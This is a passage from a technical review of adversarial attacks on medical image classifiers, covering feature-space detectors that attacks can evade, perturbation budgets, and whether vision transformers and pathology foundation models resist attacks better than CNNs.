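| Mahalanobis distance | 100 | 4.2 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Kernel density | 99.4 | 73.4 | 100 | 82.3 | 100 | 61.5 |
| LID | 99.6 | 73.2 | 100 | 49.1 | 100 | 49.3 |
| Support vector machine | 99.8 | 23.1 | 100 | 5.8 | 100 | 75.5 |
| Neural network | 100 | 58.6 | 100 | 33.7 | – | – |

This is the strongest evidence that the objective decides where the features go. The datasets, network and perturbation budget were the same, but features that every detector had recognised as abnormal now mostly passed as normal.

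An AUC below 50% means that the detector tends to score clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones. At an AUC of 4.2%, it does so for about 96% of randomly chosen pairs of one clean and one attacked retinal image. The attack had moved the attacked images' features closer to the clean average than the features of real clean images usually are.

An AUC near zero doesn't hide an attack better than an AUC of 50%, which attacked images would get if their scores had the same distribution as those of clean images. Suppose the clean features followed a Gaussian distribution in 2,048 dimensions. Their Mahalanobis scores would average 2,048, with a standard deviation of 64. An attacked image with a score of 1,500 would look more typical than any clean image, but clean images would be as rare at that score as at 2,600. A defender who knew about the attack could flag images with unusually low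 scores, though the attacker could then aim for an ordinary score.

Kernel density held up better, with AUCs of 61.5% to 82.3%. It uses plain distances, whereas the Mahalanobis distance gives most weight to directions in which clean images hardly vary, so an image can be very typical by one measure and slightly unusual by the other. The AUC still overstates how well kernel density would work as a detector, at least on retinal images. With a threshold that wrongly rejected 10% of clean retinal images, it caught 98.6% of ordinary PGD images but only 13.2% of the new ones, compared with the 10% that random flagging would catch. On chest X-rays, it still caught 50.5% of the new ones.

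These detectors were trained on ordinary attacks, so some of the drop may occur because their training data did not include the new attack. Training them on it might improve their performance, particularly for the two learned classifiers.

On the CIFAR-10 photographs, doubling the budget made BIM easier to detect but this attack harder to detect. The Mahalanobis distance's AUC against this attack fell from 82.7% to 76.4%. With a larger budget, an ordinary attack pushes the features further out, whereas an attack that takes the features into account brings them closer in.

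### Partial attempts to hide

Yao and colleagues also tried attacks that control the features less completely. One was designed only to evade the kernel density detector. On retinal images it lowered that detector's AUC to 51.6%, but the AUC was still 86.5% for the Mahalanobis distance and 90.9% for LID, so an image's features can look normal by one measure and abnormal by others.

Another attack copied the features of a randomly chosen clean image, much as Shams and colleagues later did with retinal photographs. The Mahalanobis distance detector still detected it with an AUC of 86.1%, and the neural network detector with 93.7%. Yao and colleagues attribute this to differences in background and lesions between patients, which make it hard to match another image's features in every layer within a small perturbation budget. Yao and colleagues' budget was about a fifth of the smallest that Shams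 and colleagues used.

In all five detector columns of this comparison, the figures for copying the most similar image on retinal photographs are identical to those for copying a random image on chest X-rays. At least one of the two rows is probably a copying error, and the duplication appears in both versions of the paper.

Hiding an attack's features from a detector is harder without the network's weights. Yao and colleagues tested an attacker who knew only the type of network and developed the attacks on a substitute network, with a perturbation budget of 4/256. Against a ResNet-50 on retinal images, adding the features to the attack's objective cut the Mahalanobis detector's AUC from 100% to 9.1%, but it also cut the share of diagnoses changed from 83.2% to 68.2%. On chest X-rays with the same type of network, the AUC fell only from 95.4% to 85.9%.

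An objective can also push features away from where they started without specifying where they should go. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (2026) describes a single pattern for tissue slides, optimized to make each image's features as unlike the originals as possible, without reference to any diagnosis. Such an objective does not require the features to move near another class or stay within the clean range.

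### Attacks aimed at lesions

Ma and colleagues argued that attacks are easy to detect because they cause distortions outside the lesion. They suggested that attacks aimed at the lesion itself might produce features that a detector couldn't distinguish from normal ones.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, confined the perturbation to the lesion in skin and retinal photographs. Their attack succeeded on an average of 90.3% of images in a five-grade retinal task, including attacks on networks not used to develop it, but on only 37.4% in a two-class skin task. They give the perturbation's size limit as 0.01 of the pixel range in one place and 0.1 in another, which makes these rates hard to compare with those of other studies.

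They also examined maps of the image regions that most influence the diagnosis. After the attack, the network relied less on the lesion and more on the surrounding area, as Ma and colleagues had found with ordinary attacks. But LatAtk's objective explicitly rewards a change in these maps, so they can't show what limiting the perturbation to the lesion does by itself. The maps also don't directly test Ma and colleagues' suggestion, which concerns where the feature vector ends up rather than where in the image the network responds.

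In *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Hyperspectral Imaging Exploiting Spectral-Spatial Dependencies and Multiscale Features*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) attacked images that record many wavelengths at every pixel. Against one CNN, their attack cut accuracy on the lesion class to 10.3% while overall accuracy stayed at 86.6%. Accuracy does not measure whether the attacked lesions took on the features of healthy tissue or features that no clean tissue has.

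## Whether medical images shift more than photographs

Ma and colleagues claim that a perturbation disturbs a network more when the image is medical than when it is a photograph, so attackers need smaller perturbations and the attacked features stand out more. These two effects need separate evidence because an easy attack doesn't imply a large shift in features. Even a small shift can flip a diagnosis if the clean image already lay near the decision boundary.

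### The gap in perturbation budgets

Ma and colleagues measured the difficulty of an attack by the smallest perturbation budget at which nearly every attempt succeeds. BIM, PGD and CW all reached that point below 1/255 on their retinal, chest and skin classifiers, while they put the necessary budget for ordinary photographs above 8/255. Even FGSM, a single-step attack, cut accuracy at 1/255 to 1.15% on retinal photographs and 1.90% on chest X-rays, though the skin classifier kept 29.98%.

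They also made the chest X-ray task harder by adding "mass" and then "nodule" to the original two labels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Classes | Clean images | FGSM, 0.3/255 | PGD, 0.3/255 | FGSM, 1/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 93.99 | 16.26 | 0.56 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 90.01 | 10.07 | 0.30 | 2.14 |
| 4 | 84.26 | 3.01 | 0.08 | 0.74 |

At 0.3/255, these two attacks became more effective with each extra class, and lower clean accuracy explains only part of the increase. Accuracy under FGSM was 17% of clean accuracy with two classes and 4% with four. This is expected, because an untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. By the same logic, an untargeted attack should be easier on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, than on a two-class X-ray task.

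Ma and colleagues took the figure of 8/255 from a test that didn't match their own, in which Kurakin and colleagues attacked an Inception V3 network on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The figure is for targeted attacks, which aimed to make the network choose the class with the lowest predicted probability out of 1,000. Kurakin and colleagues' untargeted FGSM attack halved accuracy at 2/255, the smallest budget they tried.

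Photograph classifiers also break at budgets far below 8/255. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) reports that an ordinary ResNet-50, the design Ma and colleagues used, fell from 76.9% to 17.8% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level. At 4/255, the network got every photograph wrong. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021), ShuffleNet, a small CNN, kept only 6.1% accuracy under the same attack with a budget of at most 0.01, or 2.6 grey levels.

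The X-ray classifier still looks more fragile, since PGD at 0.3/255 cut its accuracy to 0.56%. But the comparison mixes different attacks and numbers of classes, and the true gap is probably much smaller than the difference between 1/255 and 8/255 suggests.

### Pushing the features directly

Yao and colleagues ran a stress test that attacked the features of a ResNet-50 instead of its diagnosis. They used ten steps of BIM, with a budget of 1/256, to push the average activation of a chosen layer as high as possible in one version and as low as possible in the other. They then compared the activations before and after the attack, at several depths, for retinal photographs, chest X-rays, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The activations changed by a larger ratio for the medical images than for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

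This is the most direct evidence that medical features can shift further, because the attack ignores the class scores. Its weakness is that the ratio depends on the size of the original activations. Suppose a layer's average activation is 0.2 for X-rays and 1.0 for photographs. An attack that adds 0.2 to both doubles the first but raises the second by only 20%, although the features moved equally far. Dividing the movement by the typical distance between the features of two clean images, as in the normalised displacement described earlier, would correct for this.

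The test also shows how far an attacker could push the features, which may differ from how far an ordinary attack pushes them. An average can stay constant while individual features move far in opposite directions.

### The number of pixels

Yao and colleagues also report that their attacks changed fewer than 95% of predictions at budgets below 0.5/256 for chest X-rays and 8/256 for CIFAR-10, a 16-fold difference. However, their X-rays had 196,608 pixel values each, while a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072. If every pixel had the same weight, the smaller budget on the X-ray would move a weighted sum four times as far as the larger budget on the photograph. The difference in budgets may therefore reflect image size more than content, unless they enlarged the photographs first, which they don't mention.

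Yao and colleagues' results on CT scans support the same conclusion. The three-dimensional brain scans had about 11 times as many values as the X-rays and were easier to attack at budgets of 0.01/256 to 0.2/256. When they halved the scans' resolution along each axis, which left an eighth of the values, the network became much harder to fool. This comparison is better controlled than the one with CIFAR-10 because the patients and diagnoses stayed the same. It supports Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that attacks work by adding up many tiny effects.

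### Classes that look alike

Konz and Mazurowski (2024) make a better-matched comparison in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*. They trained six CNNs on seven radiology datasets and on four standard datasets of everyday images: ImageNet, CIFAR-10, house numbers and handwritten digits. Every task had two classes and used training sets of 500 to 1,750 images, resized to 224 by 224 pixels. When they attacked each network with FGSM at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, the loss typically rose more on the radiology images.

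Their explanation is that images with different diagnoses can look very similar. A small tumour changes the label of a breast scan but little else in the picture, whereas photographs of different objects usually look quite distinct. They call this property label sharpness and estimate it from 1,000 images, with labels $y$ of 0 or 1:

$$\hat K = \max_{j,k} \frac{|y_j - y_k|}{\|x_j - x_k\|}$$

The numerator is zero for two images with the same label, so $\hat K$ is 1 divided by the distance between the closest pair with different labels. $\hat K$ was typically about 0.00025 for radiology and 0.0001 for everyday images, so the closest such pair was about 2.5 times as far apart in everyday images as in radiology.

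Across all the datasets, sharpness correlated with the damage from attacks at 1/255, with coefficients between 0.47 and 0.77 depending on the network. The coefficients were between 0.26 and 0.69 among the radiology datasets alone, but between −0.24 and −0.39 among the everyday images, where they became more negative at larger attack budgets. The everyday figures are uncertain because they come from only four datasets, but some of the overall correlation may come from other differences between radiology and everyday images.

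The classifiers also differed in quality. With 1,000 training images, a ResNet-18 had a test loss of 1.35 on chest X-rays and 0.53 on CIFAR-10, so the radiology networks may have been easier to attack partly because they were worse classifiers. Konz and Mazurowski matched the number of classes, the training set sizes and the resolution, but not classifier quality. Ma and colleagues and Yao and colleagues matched neither the task nor classifier quality.

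The theory that links sharpness to attacks also has a gap. Konz and Mazurowski prove that, with enough training images, a network's output changes about as steeply between real images as the labels do. They then use a known result that a smaller perturbation may be enough to fool a steeper network. But their proof covers only real images, and a network can be much steeper in the directions that attacks use than between any two scans.

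A sharpness of 0.00025 means that the closest pair of differently labelled scans is 4,000 apart, which is possible only if pixels run from 0 to 255 (the paper gives a range of 0 to 1). For greyscale images, that is a typical difference of about 18 grey levels per pixel, whereas an attack can succeed by changing each pixel by one or two. Similar-looking classes may make attacks easier, but an attacked scan is still far closer to its original than to any scan with the other diagnosis.

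### Texture

Ma and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that medical images have complex biological textures. They drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that affect the loss most, and in some medical images the marked area was much larger than in photographs. A larger area would give an attacker more pixels that are useful to change. Ma and colleagues consider this only a partial explanation, because photographs can have complex textures too.

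In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) measured how attacks change texture in the image itself. They used CT scans of a plastic block containing small cylinders. A network predicted where the cylinder was and how confident a person would be of seeing it, on a four-point scale. For 723 scans, they calculated 93 hand-defined measures of brightness and texture before and after attacks that most people wouldn't notice.

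Most of the measures barely moved, whether or not the attack succeeded. The main exception was cluster shade, which describes how lopsided the mix of neighbouring grey levels is. It rose by about 35% under FGSM and 20% under CW in successful attacks on the confidence score, but hardly changed in attacks on the predicted location. Cluster shade can be close to zero, so a large percentage change may be small in absolute terms.

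Balli and colleagues applied these formulas to the pixels, not to the features inside the network. One would expect a faint perturbation to leave image measures stable, and the network's features could still have moved a long way. The result is consistent with a network sensitive to fine texture, but without photographs for comparison it can't show that medical texture makes attacks easier.

### Networks too large for the task

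Ma and colleagues favoured the explanation that networks designed to recognise 1,000 kinds of object are too large for a simple medical task. They plotted how the loss changed as they moved individual images in two directions at once, by up to 8/255 in each. One direction came from the gradient of the attacked network and the other from separately trained networks. The loss rose very steeply around medical images and stayed fairly flat around photographs.

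Saying that the loss is steep nearly restates the problem, since steepness is what allows a small perturbation to work. Ma and colleagues used ResNet-50 throughout, so their plots can't show whether a smaller network would have had a flatter loss.

In *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) did vary the network. They trained four ResNets of 8 to 50 layers and CBR-LargeT, a plain CNN with five convolutional layers, ten times each on chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal cross-sections. All started from random weights and reached about 95% to 97% accuracy on clean images. The table gives their percentage accuracy under a PGD attack aimed at the least likely class.

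| Images | Budget in grey levels | CBR-LargeT | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-ray | 1 | 88.37 | 15.07 | 7.10 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Skin | 0.1 | 92.63 | 53.30 | 38.17 | 41.83 | 43.63 |
| Retinal cross-section | 2 | 78.35 | 55.85 | 35.23 | 37.98 | 36.13 |

Comparing networks within a row is much fairer than comparing medical images with photographs, because the task and resolution are the same and clean accuracy is nearly equal. (Each of the four ResNets has the same clean accuracy, to two decimals, on the skin images as on the retinal images, so one set is probably a copying error.) The choice of network can greatly affect robustness. A chest X-ray classifier can resist a perturbation budget of 1/255 without any defence and without any loss of clean accuracy.

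The evidence that network size is the cause is weaker. Rodriguez and colleagues chose the budgets in the table to maximize the gap between the best and worst networks. Beyond ResNet-8, adding layers made no consistent difference on the skin and retinal images. Most of the gap is between CBR-LargeT and the ResNets, which differ in filter size and connections as well as depth.

CBR-LargeT, the most robust network, was the shallowest but may not have been the smallest. With the filters that Rodriguez and colleagues describe, its convolutions have about 8.5 million weights, while the original ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 have under half a million each. If they used those versions, CBR-LargeT was far from the smallest. The ranking also changed when they trained the ResNets on attacked images. ResNet-50 then did best on the retinal cross-sections, though ResNet-8 was still best on the other two.

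Hirano and colleagues had earlier found that network design made little difference to how vulnerable a network was to universal perturbations, but Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the study compared only large networks. Researchers also disagree about how a network's size and complexity affect its robustness in general. Ma and colleagues cite Mądry and colleagues as support for the idea that an overly complex network makes the loss steep, while Rodriguez and colleagues cite the same paper for the finding that larger networks resist attacks better.

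### Decision boundaries drawn on a t-SNE map

To explain their results, Rodriguez and colleagues tried to draw the networks' decision boundaries. They used t-SNE to reduce the features of clean and attacked images to two dimensions, trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on the resulting positions, and drew the boundary where that classifier's label changed. For ResNet-50, the images crowded along a complicated boundary, while for CBR-LargeT they lay further from it. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that ResNet-50 is easier to attack because its images are closer to the boundary.

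The plotted boundary comes from the nearest-neighbour classifier, not the network. A network's final layer takes a weighted sum of the features, so its boundary between two classes is flat in feature space, however deep the network is. The curves in the plot come from the map and the nearest-neighbour classifier. Distances on the map are also unreliable, so a point near the plotted boundary may be far from the network's boundary.

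Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the dimensions loses information, but they still rely on the distances in the plot. For two classes, the real distance is easy to calculate from the margin $m$ and the weights:

$$d = \frac{|m|}{\|w_P - w_N\|}$$

Comparing $d$ with the distance that an attack typically moves the features would test their explanation without a map.

### Differences between medical datasets

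Medical images may vary too much for a single answer. Konz and Mazurowski found that a skin dataset had lower label sharpness than any radiology dataset. Networks trained on it were either about as vulnerable as those trained on everyday images or fell between those and the radiology networks. This fits with Ma and colleagues' skin classifier, which kept 29.98% accuracy under FGSM. Stronger attacks, however, reduced its accuracy to below 0.5%, much like that of the other two classifiers.

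Other studies found skin classifiers to be the most fragile. In the table above, a perturbation of a tenth of a grey level cut ResNet-50's accuracy to 43.63% on skin images, while two grey levels cut it to 36.13% on retinal cross-sections. In *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wasserman (2022) attacked ResNet-50 classifiers for the same three kinds of image that Ma and colleagues used. At a perturbation budget of 0.01, the skin classifier's accuracy fell to zero, while the retinal classifier's fell by only about 3%.

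The chest X-ray classifier was still 80.5% accurate at a budget of 0.32, or 82 grey levels per pixel. An attack that can change pixels that much should defeat almost any undefended network. Either the attack failed, or the network gave nearly the same answer for every X-ray, or Wasserman measured the budgets on a different scale. Switching to another CNN, InceptionResNetV2, made the chest classifier far easier to attack. These results are therefore poor evidence that chest X-rays resist attacks, but they show that the outcome depends heavily on the network and the setup.

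### Whether attention leaves the lesion

If attacks shift features further in medical images than in photographs, they might also change which parts of the image the network responds to. In Ma and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps, attacks moved the highlighted area off the lesion in medical images, but in photographs they moved it only to a less important part of the same object, such as from a cat's ear to its face.

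Wasserman also used Grad-CAM but found a different pattern. With ResNet-50, the maps for skin and retinal images didn't change under attack. Those for chest X-rays sometimes changed a great deal, but only when the attack succeeded. With InceptionResNetV2, the skin and retinal maps changed greatly and often came out nearly inverted, while the chest maps changed less. Some of the gradient-based saliency maps that Rodriguez and colleagues drew for ResNet-50 also barely changed after an attack.

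Failed attacks may explain part of the disagreement. The retinal ResNet-50 in Wasserman's study withstood small perturbations, and there is little reason to expect a network's map to change when its diagnosis doesn't. Failed attacks can't explain the results on skin images, where the attacks succeeded at the larger budgets and the maps still looked the same.

Grad-CAM may account for the inverted maps. Each map highlights the regions that raise one class's score. In a two-class network, a region that counts towards one diagnosis usually counts against the other. If the map before the attack is for "diseased" and the map after it is for "healthy", the second could look like a negative of the first even if the features had not changed. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Wasserman says whether the class was kept fixed. Drawing both maps for the same class would show how much of the change comes from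 the features.

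## Whether transformers and foundation models shift less

Most of the feature measurements so far come from CNNs, but most newer foundation models (large pre-trained networks whose features developers reuse for many tasks) are vision transformers. If attention kept features from shifting under attack, a hospital could protect its classifiers by choosing a transformer. Two studies of tissue slides seem to disagree on whether it does, partly because their perturbation budgets differ about fiftyfold.

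### A ResNet and a transformer on tissue slides

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT to distinguish three subtypes of kidney cancer, using slides from 897 patients, and tested both on 249 patients from another collection. They labeled each tile with its slide's diagnosis and averaged the tile scores for each patient. The table shows the AUC under PGD, with and without adversarial training.

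| Network | Clean | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| ViT | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| ViT, adversarially trained | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

The ordinary ResNet and ViT were equally good on clean slides, but at the largest perturbation budget the ResNet did worse than guessing while the ViT kept most of its performance. The ViT also held up better on a second task, separating two subtypes of stomach cancer. On that task, the ResNet's AUC fell from 0.782 to 0.380 at the smallest budget and to 0.000 at the largest, where its ranking was completely reversed.

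Adversarial training changed the ranking of the networks, with the adversarially trained ResNet outperforming both versions of the ViT at a perturbation budget of 0.0015. Training and testing used the same attack, which gave adversarial training an advantage, but it still had a larger effect than the choice of network.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also attacked 450 kidney tiles with six methods and counted how often the prediction changed. They included BiT, a CNN with more parameters and more pre-training than the ResNet. Among these methods, FAB searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, Square changes random square areas without using gradients, and AutoAttack combines PGD, FAB and Square. AdvDrop removes fine detail instead of adding noise. The table gives success rates in percent for the ordinary networks. AdvDrop has its own strength scale, so its row shows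 results at the strongest setting.

| Attack | ResNet, 0.0015 | BiT, 0.0015 | ViT, 0.0015 | ResNet, 0.1 | BiT, 0.1 | ViT, 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 46.00 | 46.00 | 12.89 | 64.22 | 62.00 | 55.11 |
| PGD | 50.22 | 45.56 | 14.44 | 64.00 | 63.33 | 60.89 |
| FAB | 44.44 | 56.44 | 12.00 | 52.00 | 58.00 | 55.11 |
| Square | 24.00 | 15.78 | 3.11 | 54.89 | 58.00 | 55.78 |
| AutoAttack | 48.67 | 56.89 | 13.33 | 54.89 | 58.00 | 55.78 |
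| AdvDrop | 55.78 | 70.00 | 45.11 | – | – | – |

At a perturbation size of 0.0015, the ViT failed least often against every attack, though by a much smaller margin against AdvDrop. At 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, all three networks failed at similar rates.

At 0.1, Square and AutoAttack have identical success rates on each network, ranging from 52% to 64%. Standard versions of these attacks skip images that the network already misclassifies, so each rate is probably the share of tiles that the network originally classified correctly, and the attacks probably flipped all of them. If so, AutoAttack at 0.0015 flipped about 89% of the tiles that the ResNet had classified correctly, 98% of BiT's and 24% of the ViT's.

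The ViT's advantage is therefore large only at budgets below half a grey level, and saving the image to an ordinary file would erase perturbations that small. The next budget tested in the study is 67 times larger, and the ViT was no longer protected at that level.

Adversarial training cut PGD's success rate at 0.0015 to 6.67% on the ResNet and 3.78% on the ViT, so the gap between the two models shrank from 36 percentage points to about three. It didn't help against AdvDrop, whose success rate rose from 55.78% to 75.78% on the ResNet and from 45.11% to 64.44% on the ViT.

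### Whether smaller gradients explain the gap

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found consistently smaller gradients in the ViT than in the ResNet. The size of the gradient doesn't change the steps of FGSM and PGD, but it does affect what each step achieves. For a small perturbation, the margin $m$ changes almost linearly, and the smallest budget that flips the diagnosis is roughly

$$\varepsilon^* \approx \frac{|m|}{\|\nabla_x m\|_1}$$

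where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values over all pixels. The simplified pneumonia classifier from the start has a margin of 2.7 and 89,401 pixel weights of 0.01, which gives a budget of 0.0030, or 0.77 grey levels. Halving every weight would double it. The linear estimate seems reasonable for the tissue tiles, because FGSM's single step did almost as well as PGD at 0.0015.

However, attacks usually compute the gradient of the loss, which can also be small because the network is confident. With two classes, the loss gradient equals in magnitude the gradient of the margin multiplied by one minus the probability of the correct class. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.999 therefore has a loss gradient 60 times smaller than an equally sensitive network that gives it 0.94, although its margin is only 2.5 times larger. Some of the difference between the ViT and the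 ResNet could come from confidence. Comparing $\varepsilon^*$ for the two networks would separate confidence from sensitivity.

Very small gradients can also make an attack fail without making the network robust, a problem called gradient masking. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read marks on scanned ballots, traces gradients of exactly zero to rounding errors in networks that were completely confident. These zero gradients made the networks look robust to attacks that rely on gradients.

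The Square attack uses only the network's outputs, so it helps check whether gradient masking explains the ViT's results. If it did, Square should have succeeded against the ViT more often than PGD. Instead, Square succeeded on 3.11% of tiles and PGD on 14.44%, and the ViT's advantage over the ResNet was proportionally larger under Square. The ViT's robustness at these perturbation budgets therefore looks real. The check isn't conclusive, because Square was also only about half as effective as PGD on the ResNet and may be weak at such small budgets.

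### How well the classes stay apart

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used PCA to reduce the features of the 150 highest-scoring tiles to two dimensions, from 2,048 for the ResNet and 768 for the ViT. On clean tiles, the ViT's classes were tighter and their centres were farther apart than the ResNet's. Under attack, the ResNet's clusters broke up more than the ViT's.

They scaled each PCA axis to run from 0 to 1, which makes the distances hard to compare between networks. If two class centres are 10 units apart on an axis where the tiles span 12, they are 0.83 apart after scaling. If an attack moves one tile far enough to stretch the span to 40, the same centres are 0.25 apart after scaling, though neither has moved.

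The ViT also resisted these attacks better, so one would expect its features to stay in better order, and that order may only reflect the lower attack success rates rather than explain them. A fairer test of whether attention protects features would compare the two networks at perturbation budgets that flip the same share of diagnoses, using the normalised displacement of the full feature vectors.

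The Grad-CAM comparison has the same weakness. Attacks spread the ResNet's highlighted area over larger, possibly irrelevant regions but didn't visibly change the ViT's, perhaps only because the attacks changed fewer of its diagnoses.

### Fairer comparisons and contradictory ones

Networks with different designs usually also differ in size and training method, which can affect robustness too. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* compares DeiT-S, a small vision transformer (about 22 million parameters), with a ResNet-50 (about 25 million) that has nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet photographs. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy, not far above the ResNet's 17.8%. At 4/255, both models got every photograph wrong.

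After adversarial training, the transformer was again more robust than the ResNet, but nearly all of the gap came from the activation function rather than from attention. Under 100 steps of PGD, DeiT-S kept 40.32% accuracy and the ResNet 32.26%. When the researchers replaced the ResNet's ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with the smooth GELU that transformers use, the ResNet reached 40.27%. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review, also says that early claims of transformer robustness came from unfair comparisons. It concludes that transformers are as vulnerable to attacks as CNNs but fail in different ways.

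Most of the medical comparisons are less careful. In *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models*, Sadik, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found the opposite of the tissue study. On photographs of five skin conditions, PGD cut a ViT's accuracy from 94.4% to 27.6%, while a ResNet-50 fell only from 94.2% to 70.0%. They attribute the gap to the ViT's global attention, but they appear to have made the perturbations on the ViT and then tested them on the CNNs. If so, the gap is weak evidence about architecture, because the ViT faced a white-box attack and the ResNet a black-box one.

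*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports that white-box attacks on transformers succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on each of four medical datasets, compared with 79.6% to 99.5% for CNNs. The networks were pre-trained on ImageNet but not fine-tuned for the medical tasks, so they would misclassify most medical images before any attack, and every misclassified image counted as a successful attack. This probably explains why a 16-fold increase in the perturbation budget hardly changed the rates. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), which studies networks trained on medical images, reports sharp falls in performance under FGSM and PGD for all four small networks tested. Design features that helped on clean and corrupted images did not prevent these falls.

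How widely a ViT spreads its attention may still affect its robustness. *PatchGuard* (2025) sorted brain MRI scans into five groups by how widely a ViT spread its attention over the patches. PGD did less damage to the network's ability to locate abnormalities in scans where attention was more spread out. Because the comparison is within one network, size and training can't explain the difference, though the scans may have differed in other respects. The result also conflicts with the claim by Sadik and colleagues that global attention makes a ViT fragile.

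### The shift inside a transformer

A ViT turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and updates the tokens through a series of blocks. An extra class token gathers information from all the patches, and its value after the last block usually serves as the feature vector. *Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) for Robust Medical Image Classification* (Almalik, Yaqub and Nandakumar, 2022) measured the distance between the tokens of clean and attacked images, using chest X-rays and retinal photographs. The distance was small in the early blocks and grew towards the last ones, much as Valentim and colleagues found with CNNs.

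Unnormalized distances between clean and attacked features can grow with depth because the tokens themselves get larger. Almalik and colleagues offer evidence that doesn't depend on scale. They trained small classifiers on the patch tokens of the first five blocks and combined their votes with the final layer's. On retinal photographs attacked with BIM at a budget of 0.003, the combined vote was 77.50% accurate, down from 85.62% on clean images, while the ViT alone fell from 97.64% to 0.30%. The early features therefore retained useful information, at least when the attack targeted only the final output.

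The ViT's own collapse weakens the case for transformers more. It happened at a budget of 0.003, which is only twice the largest sub-visual budget in the tissue study and still below one grey level. The tasks differ, so the two results don't conflict directly, but a ViT evidently doesn't protect every kind of medical image at such budgets. Shams and colleagues also matched the features of different patients' images on medical transformers, which supports the same conclusion.

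### One pattern against seven foundation models

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, attacked seven pathology models, all transformers, with a universal pattern like the one described earlier, which pushes features away from their clean values without aiming at any diagnosis. They optimized the pattern only on UNI2-h, then added it to unseen tiles to test all seven models. They had trained a linear classifier on each model's clean features to recognise nine types of colorectal tissue.

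The pattern reduced UNI2-h's accuracy to 12.27%, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine equally common classes. It also reduced accuracy on the six models not used to design it. Prov-GigaPath fell from 96.42% to 48.69% and Virchow2 from 97.23% to 25.52%. Random noise of the same magnitude had a negligible effect on all seven models, so the damage comes from the pattern's structure rather than its magnitude.

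Wang and colleagues' pattern could change each pixel by up to 20 grey levels, or 0.078 of the range. That is about 50 times the budget at which Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found the ViT much more robust, but their ViT also failed at 0.1, so the two studies are compatible. Wang and colleagues tested no CNNs, so their results don't show whether a CNN would have done better or worse. They show that pre-training on a huge collection of slides doesn't protect a transformer at this budget, even when the attacker has never had access to the model.

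The pattern was less effective on six tumour types from a separate collection of slides, where accuracy fell by only about 20%. Perturbations that Wang and colleagues optimized for individual tiles through the classifier's output cut accuracy on those tiles from 97.37% to zero but left it at 95.00% on other tiles.

### Classes that collapse together

In the UMAP plot from Wang and colleagues, the nine tissue types form separate clusters before the attack and merge into a shape with little visible order afterwards. In their PCA plot, the attacked tiles form one tight group, while the clean tiles spread out by type.

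Collapse is a third pattern, besides outliers and movement into another class, in which images with different diagnoses end up with similar features. These images may gather in an empty region of feature space, which would also make them outliers, or among the clean images of one class. If the collapse were complete, the classifier would assign every tile to the same class, and its accuracy would equal that class's share of the test images.

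A perturbation can shift the features of all classes together, or it can also push the classes closer to one another. Suppose three tissue types have average features at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). If the perturbation adds (20, 20) to every image's features, the averages move to (20, 20), (30, 20) and (20, 30). A classifier trained on clean tiles may misclassify most of the perturbed tiles, but the types are as far apart as before, and a new classifier could separate them easily. If the averages instead move to (20, 20), (21, 20) and (20, 21), the distances between them shrink tenfold, and ordinary variation within each type may be enough to mix them up.

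The objective does not require a collapse. A plausible reason for one is that every tile contains the same pattern. If the model responds more strongly to the pattern than to the tissue beneath it, the features of all the tiles will become alike.

The plots suggest a collapse but don't prove it, given the limits of UMAP and PCA. Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack destroys the linear separability of the features. Their accuracy figures don't establish this, because they measured classifiers trained on clean features, which would also fail if the attack only shifted the features. Training a new linear classifier on attacked features and testing it on other attacked tiles would distinguish a shift from a loss of separability.

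### Chest X-ray and image-text models

Evidence on the features of other medical foundation models is thinner. In *Cracks in Embeddings*, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) tested four transformers trained to predict the features of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. Three learned from medical images and the fourth, I-JEPA, from ImageNet photographs. The researchers froze each network, trained a small classifier on its features to recognise 14 chest findings, and measured the cosine similarity between the features of clean and altered X-rays.

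I-JEPA's features shifted most. The Boundary Attack, a black-box method, reduced their cosine similarity to 0.39 and the model's AUC from 0.65 to 0.53, while the AUC of the three medical networks fell by at most 0.01. The attack starts with a large random change and shrinks it for as long as the diagnosis stays wrong. Mansur and colleagues allowed it only 80 queries, which probably left much of the random change in place. The result may therefore reflect sensitivity to noise more than to a carefully optimized perturbation, especially since their lowest similarity, 0.33, came from plain random noise.

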